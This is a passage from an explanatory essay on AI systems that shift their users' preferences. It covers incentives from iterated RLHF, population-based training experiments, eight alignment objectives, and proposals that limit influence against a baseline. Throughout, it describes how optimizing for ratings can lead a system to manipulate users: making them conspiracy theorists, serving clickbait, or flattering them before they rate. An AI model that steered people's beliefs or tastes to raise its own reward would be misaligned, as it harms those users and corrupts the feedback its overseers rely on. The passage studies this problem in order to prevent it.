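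Selection over longer periods explains only part of this, because cooperation also appeared when copying happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation contributes. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the last step too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards. Q-learning, a simple method that estimates the value of each action from experience, can make the same mistake without any outer selection. It kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

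The last experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing an article on a topic increased a user's interest in that topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders above 60% accuracy, it produced more change at the same accuracy. Below 60% it produced less, perhaps because weak recommenders couldn't exploit the effect.

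The researchers built these effects into their simulated users, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily real readers change. It does show that the training procedure can matter even when the objective stays the same. The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that another learner benefits from its influence. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the recommender.

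Iterated RLHF may have a similar outer loop. Suppose a company releases several chatbots, each trained only on current comparisons, and after six months keeps the one with the best ratings. If one of them has changed its users' tastes in its own favour, it has an advantage it wouldn't have had in a comparison on the first day, even though no training run rewarded it for changing them.

### Why a short horizon is not enough

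Rewarding a system only for immediate results protects natural Bob, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can encourage other kinds of influence. In another of their examples, clickbait earns more reward than ordinary news at first but leaves readers disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that maximizes reward over a single step chooses clickbait, while a longer horizon leads it to choose ordinary news. They report that this problem was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

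A longer horizon gives a system more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from doing so. Carroll and colleagues study cases where a person can change once and never change back. They prove that if the best average reward is higher after the change than without it, then causing the change is optimal for a system that maximizes the person's evaluation at each step, provided the horizon is long enough.

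Influence can also happen within a single comparison. In standard RLHF, people rate a response after reading it, and by then it may have flattered them or hidden something from them. Carroll and colleagues therefore liken standard RLHF to an objective that uses the person's evaluation at the end of the interaction. Under that objective, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is optimal even if the interaction lasts only one step.

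### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for a system that can change the person it serves.

| Objective | What the system maximizes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's evaluation at each step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The evaluation at the end | Does so even with one step |
| Initial reward | The evaluation at the start | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
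| Natural shifts reward | The evaluations the person would have had without the system | Can push people into lives they dislike |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how the person would have changed | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The evaluation of the next step only | Produces clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation that somebody has declared correct | Depends on who chose it |
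| ParetoUD | Outcomes at least as good as inaction according to every version of the person | Often allows only inaction |

A system that relies on a person's initial evaluation can still push him into a life he hates, even though it seems to gain nothing by changing him. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it if he became one. Without the system, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. Both his initial evaluation and the one he would have had without the system favour encouraging him, so a system that maximizes either will make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would by then hate it.

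ParetoUD avoids this by requiring that no version of the person consider the system worse than doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this requirement, it picks one where no other such policy is better for one version without being worse for another. The requirement blocks the conspiracy theories but also rules out a lot of useful help. In one variant of Bob's story, Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. ParetoUD rules out the nudge because tired Diana dislikes it, even though energized Diana is glad of it.

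Diana's story has the same rewards and transitions as Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana, but no rule based only on rewards and transitions can do both. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and use invented rewards, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. More data about Bob's and Diana's preferences wouldn't help, because the system in these examples already knows them perfectly.

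### Foresight when preferences can change

Foresighted training accounts for how the policy will affect the next reward model, but its derivation assumes that the policy doesn't affect how people rate a given response.

Suppose it does, and let $U_\omega(y)$ be people's rating of response $y$ after they have used a policy with parameters $\omega$. If the refitted reward model learns these ratings exactly, the policy's average score after the refit changes at the rate

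$$\nabla_\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\omega}\big[U_\omega(y)\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[U_\omega(y)\,\nabla_\omega\log\pi_\omega(y)\big]}_{\text{give people more of what they like}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\omega U_\omega(y)\big]}_{\text{make people like what they get}}.$$

Ordinary training leaves out the second term. Foresighted training includes it, and so rewards the policy for changing people.

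The two-style chatbot shows how much difference this can make. When a share $q$ of its answers is chatty, people come to favour the chatty style by $k(q-\tfrac12)$ points. If we set the average of the two scores to zero, the policy's average score after the refit is

$$q\cdot\tfrac{k}{2}\big(q-\tfrac12\big)-(1-q)\cdot\tfrac{k}{2}\big(q-\tfrac12\big)=k\big(q-\tfrac12\big)^2.$$

The slope of the foresighted policy's expected score is $2k(q-\tfrac12)$, while ordinary training, which treats the scores as fixed, uses $k(q-\tfrac12)$. Foresight therefore doubles the push towards whichever style is already ahead. With $k=1$ and $\tau=0.4$, ordinary retraining brings a slightly chatty policy back to an even mix, but the foresighted policy moves away from it until about 86% of its answers are chatty. The foresighted policy raises its score by strengthening people's preference for what it already does.

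If $k$ is zero, people's tastes don't respond and foresight changes nothing in this example. So a developer would need some idea of $k$ before deciding whether foresighted training is safe. The lookahead version doesn't remove this need, because it relies on how a response's score changes from one reward model to the next. Those changes look the same whether the new reward model has corrected an error or users have changed their minds.

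A developer could try to keep the useful part of foresight by predicting how new comparisons will change the reward model while treating people's preferences as fixed. This would leave out the second term, but the developer would still have to choose which preferences to hold fixed.

### Limiting influence relative to a baseline

A 2022 paper by Carroll and other researchers, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposes judging recommendations by the preferences people would have had without the system. It calls the changes that would have happened anyway natural preference shifts. Suppose a reader would have lost interest in celebrity news within a year without any recommender. Under this proposal, the system should judge next year's recommendations by what that reader would have liked by then, even if a year of recommended celebrity news has kept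 the reader interested in it.

This avoids holding people to their original preferences, but it gives no credit for helping people improve in ways they wouldn't have managed alone, as a good teacher does. It can also still push Derek into poetry. And nobody can observe what a person would have wanted without the system. The researchers estimated this in simulations that assumed a particular model of how preferences affect choices.

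A newer proposal limits the amount of change instead. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, compare a person's expected preferences at time $t$ under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. Writing $h_t$ for the person's preferences and $d$ for a measure of distance, they define

$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[h_t]\big),\qquad \sum_t\Delta(t)\le B,\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for all }t.$$

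$B$ limits the total influence over the whole period, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the influence at any one time. For example, suppose a chatbot raises a user's preference for chatty answers by 0.1 points a month, while under the baseline it would stay at zero. Over five months, the distances from the baseline are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5. With $B=2$ and $\delta_{\max}=0.35$, the chatbot stays within $B$ but exceeds $\delta_{\max}$ from the fourth month on.

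Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit how fast preferences change, but the formula limits how far they are from the baseline. It would allow a sudden jump of 0.3 in the first month but not a slow drift to 0.4. The formula also compares averages, so a policy equally likely to push someone a point in either direction would count as having no influence. A developer could fix both problems by limiting the change from one month to the next and comparing whole distributions.

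It's harder to decide how much influence is too much, since a limit on distance treats good and bad changes alike. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine the limit with other conditions. One is that the system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. This could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's because it uses information that isn't in their rewards, provided that the conspiracy theories are false and the trainer tells Diana nothing untrue. Another condition is that people must endorse what happened once it is over, but if Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he presumably would.

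### Who chooses the baseline?

Both proposals depend on a comparison with an alternative, and there are usually several. Suppose a year with a chatbot raises a user's preference for chatty answers from zero to 0.5 points. The preference would have stayed at zero without a chatbot and reached 0.4 with a competitor's. The measured influence is then 0.5 points against the first baseline and 0.1 against the second, so a developer who chooses the baseline can make the same product look five times less influential.

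It isn't always clear what counts as doing nothing, either. A news site has to put something at the top of the page. Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example, and admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Even where inaction is well defined, it may be a poor baseline. Kanwal and Tran note that it suits attempts to limit manipulation, but not cases where people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. For an educational system, they suggest comparing its influence with that of a human tutor. They leave the choice of baseline open, and that choice clearly requires judging which influences are good for people. *Performative Paternalism* (2025), a philosophical paper, considers four strategies for preventing illegitimate influence on values and finds that none is satisfactory on its own.

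Removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences requires less agreement about values, because nobody has to specify in advance which changes are acceptable. Krueger and colleagues distinguish this from giving the system an incentive to preserve preferences. Removing the incentive to change them leaves people free to change their minds when they hear a good argument. But the system can still change people by accident, so someone would still have to measure its effects.

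A randomized trial could measure a model's effects on people's interests against any baseline that researchers can give to a comparison group, such as last year's model or no chatbot. It can't determine which comparison ought to count. Users, developers and regulators may disagree about that, and developers have an obvious stake in the answer.

### Is performative prediction the wrong lens?

Nora Ammann's essay *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* applies performative prediction to changes in human values. Ammann argues that a firm with enough performative power, meaning the ability to steer people, will tend to make those people's values simpler and easier to predict. An AI assistant might perform better, for example, if its user always wanted a burger and fries.

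In a comment under the essay, Micah Carroll, the lead author of the DR-MDP paper, calls performative prediction and performative power a "potentially misleading lens" for this problem. He notes that a system may sometimes gain by making people less predictable, if their new preferences are easier to satisfy. He distinguishes accidental influence from influence that the objective rewards. Most recommenders optimize only the next click, so any narrowing of taste they cause is probably accidental. But he cites two papers that found that recommenders trained for long-term engagement do have incentives to manipulate users.

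Carroll prefers to analyse the problem as sequential decision-making, with the person as part of the environment. Work on performative power focuses on firms that steer people for profit. Carroll thinks even a benevolent firm could get the objective wrong, because nobody knows how to specify which changes in people are legitimate. The standard analysis of steering also looks only one deployment ahead, while people's values change over many interactions. Reinforcement learning already accounts for such changes, and Carroll expects developers to train most advanced systems on objectives that span many steps.

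Much of Carroll's comment is right. The theory of performative prediction doesn't say whose preferences should count, and DR-MDPs make that question explicit. Chen and Hanasusanto (2026), in *Online Performative Decision Making*, similarly complain that existing models are mostly used to study whether repeated deployment converges, while a hospital or transport agency often has to manage a single changing population that it can't reset. Their framework treats the population's distribution as the state, and each action affects both the current reward and the next distribution. Mandal and colleagues had already extended performative prediction to policies that act over time, so performative prediction and DR-MDPs are less separate than Carroll suggests.

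His point about profit-seeking firms is also more an objection to performative power than to performative prediction, because the distribution map doesn't depend on why people respond or what the firm intended. Bob's two stable reward models would arise even if the developer only wanted to give him what he likes.

Ammann's reply probably gives the best answer to the rest. She agrees that today's recommenders are short-sighted, but argues that whether their influence is accidental depends on what we count as the optimizer. A recommender may optimize only for the next click while the company that runs it keeps whichever versions bring people back. Population-based training had the same structure in experiments by Krueger and colleagues, where each learner was short-sighted but the selection among learners was not.

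The best description of iterated RLHF therefore depends on what the developer does between rounds. If the developer only refits the reward model to the latest comparisons, nothing in the process maximizes long-term reward, and a model of a far-sighted agent would wrongly predict that natural Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist. If the developer chooses between policies by how users rate them after months of use, Carroll's model may fit better, even if no single policy was trained to plan that far ahead.
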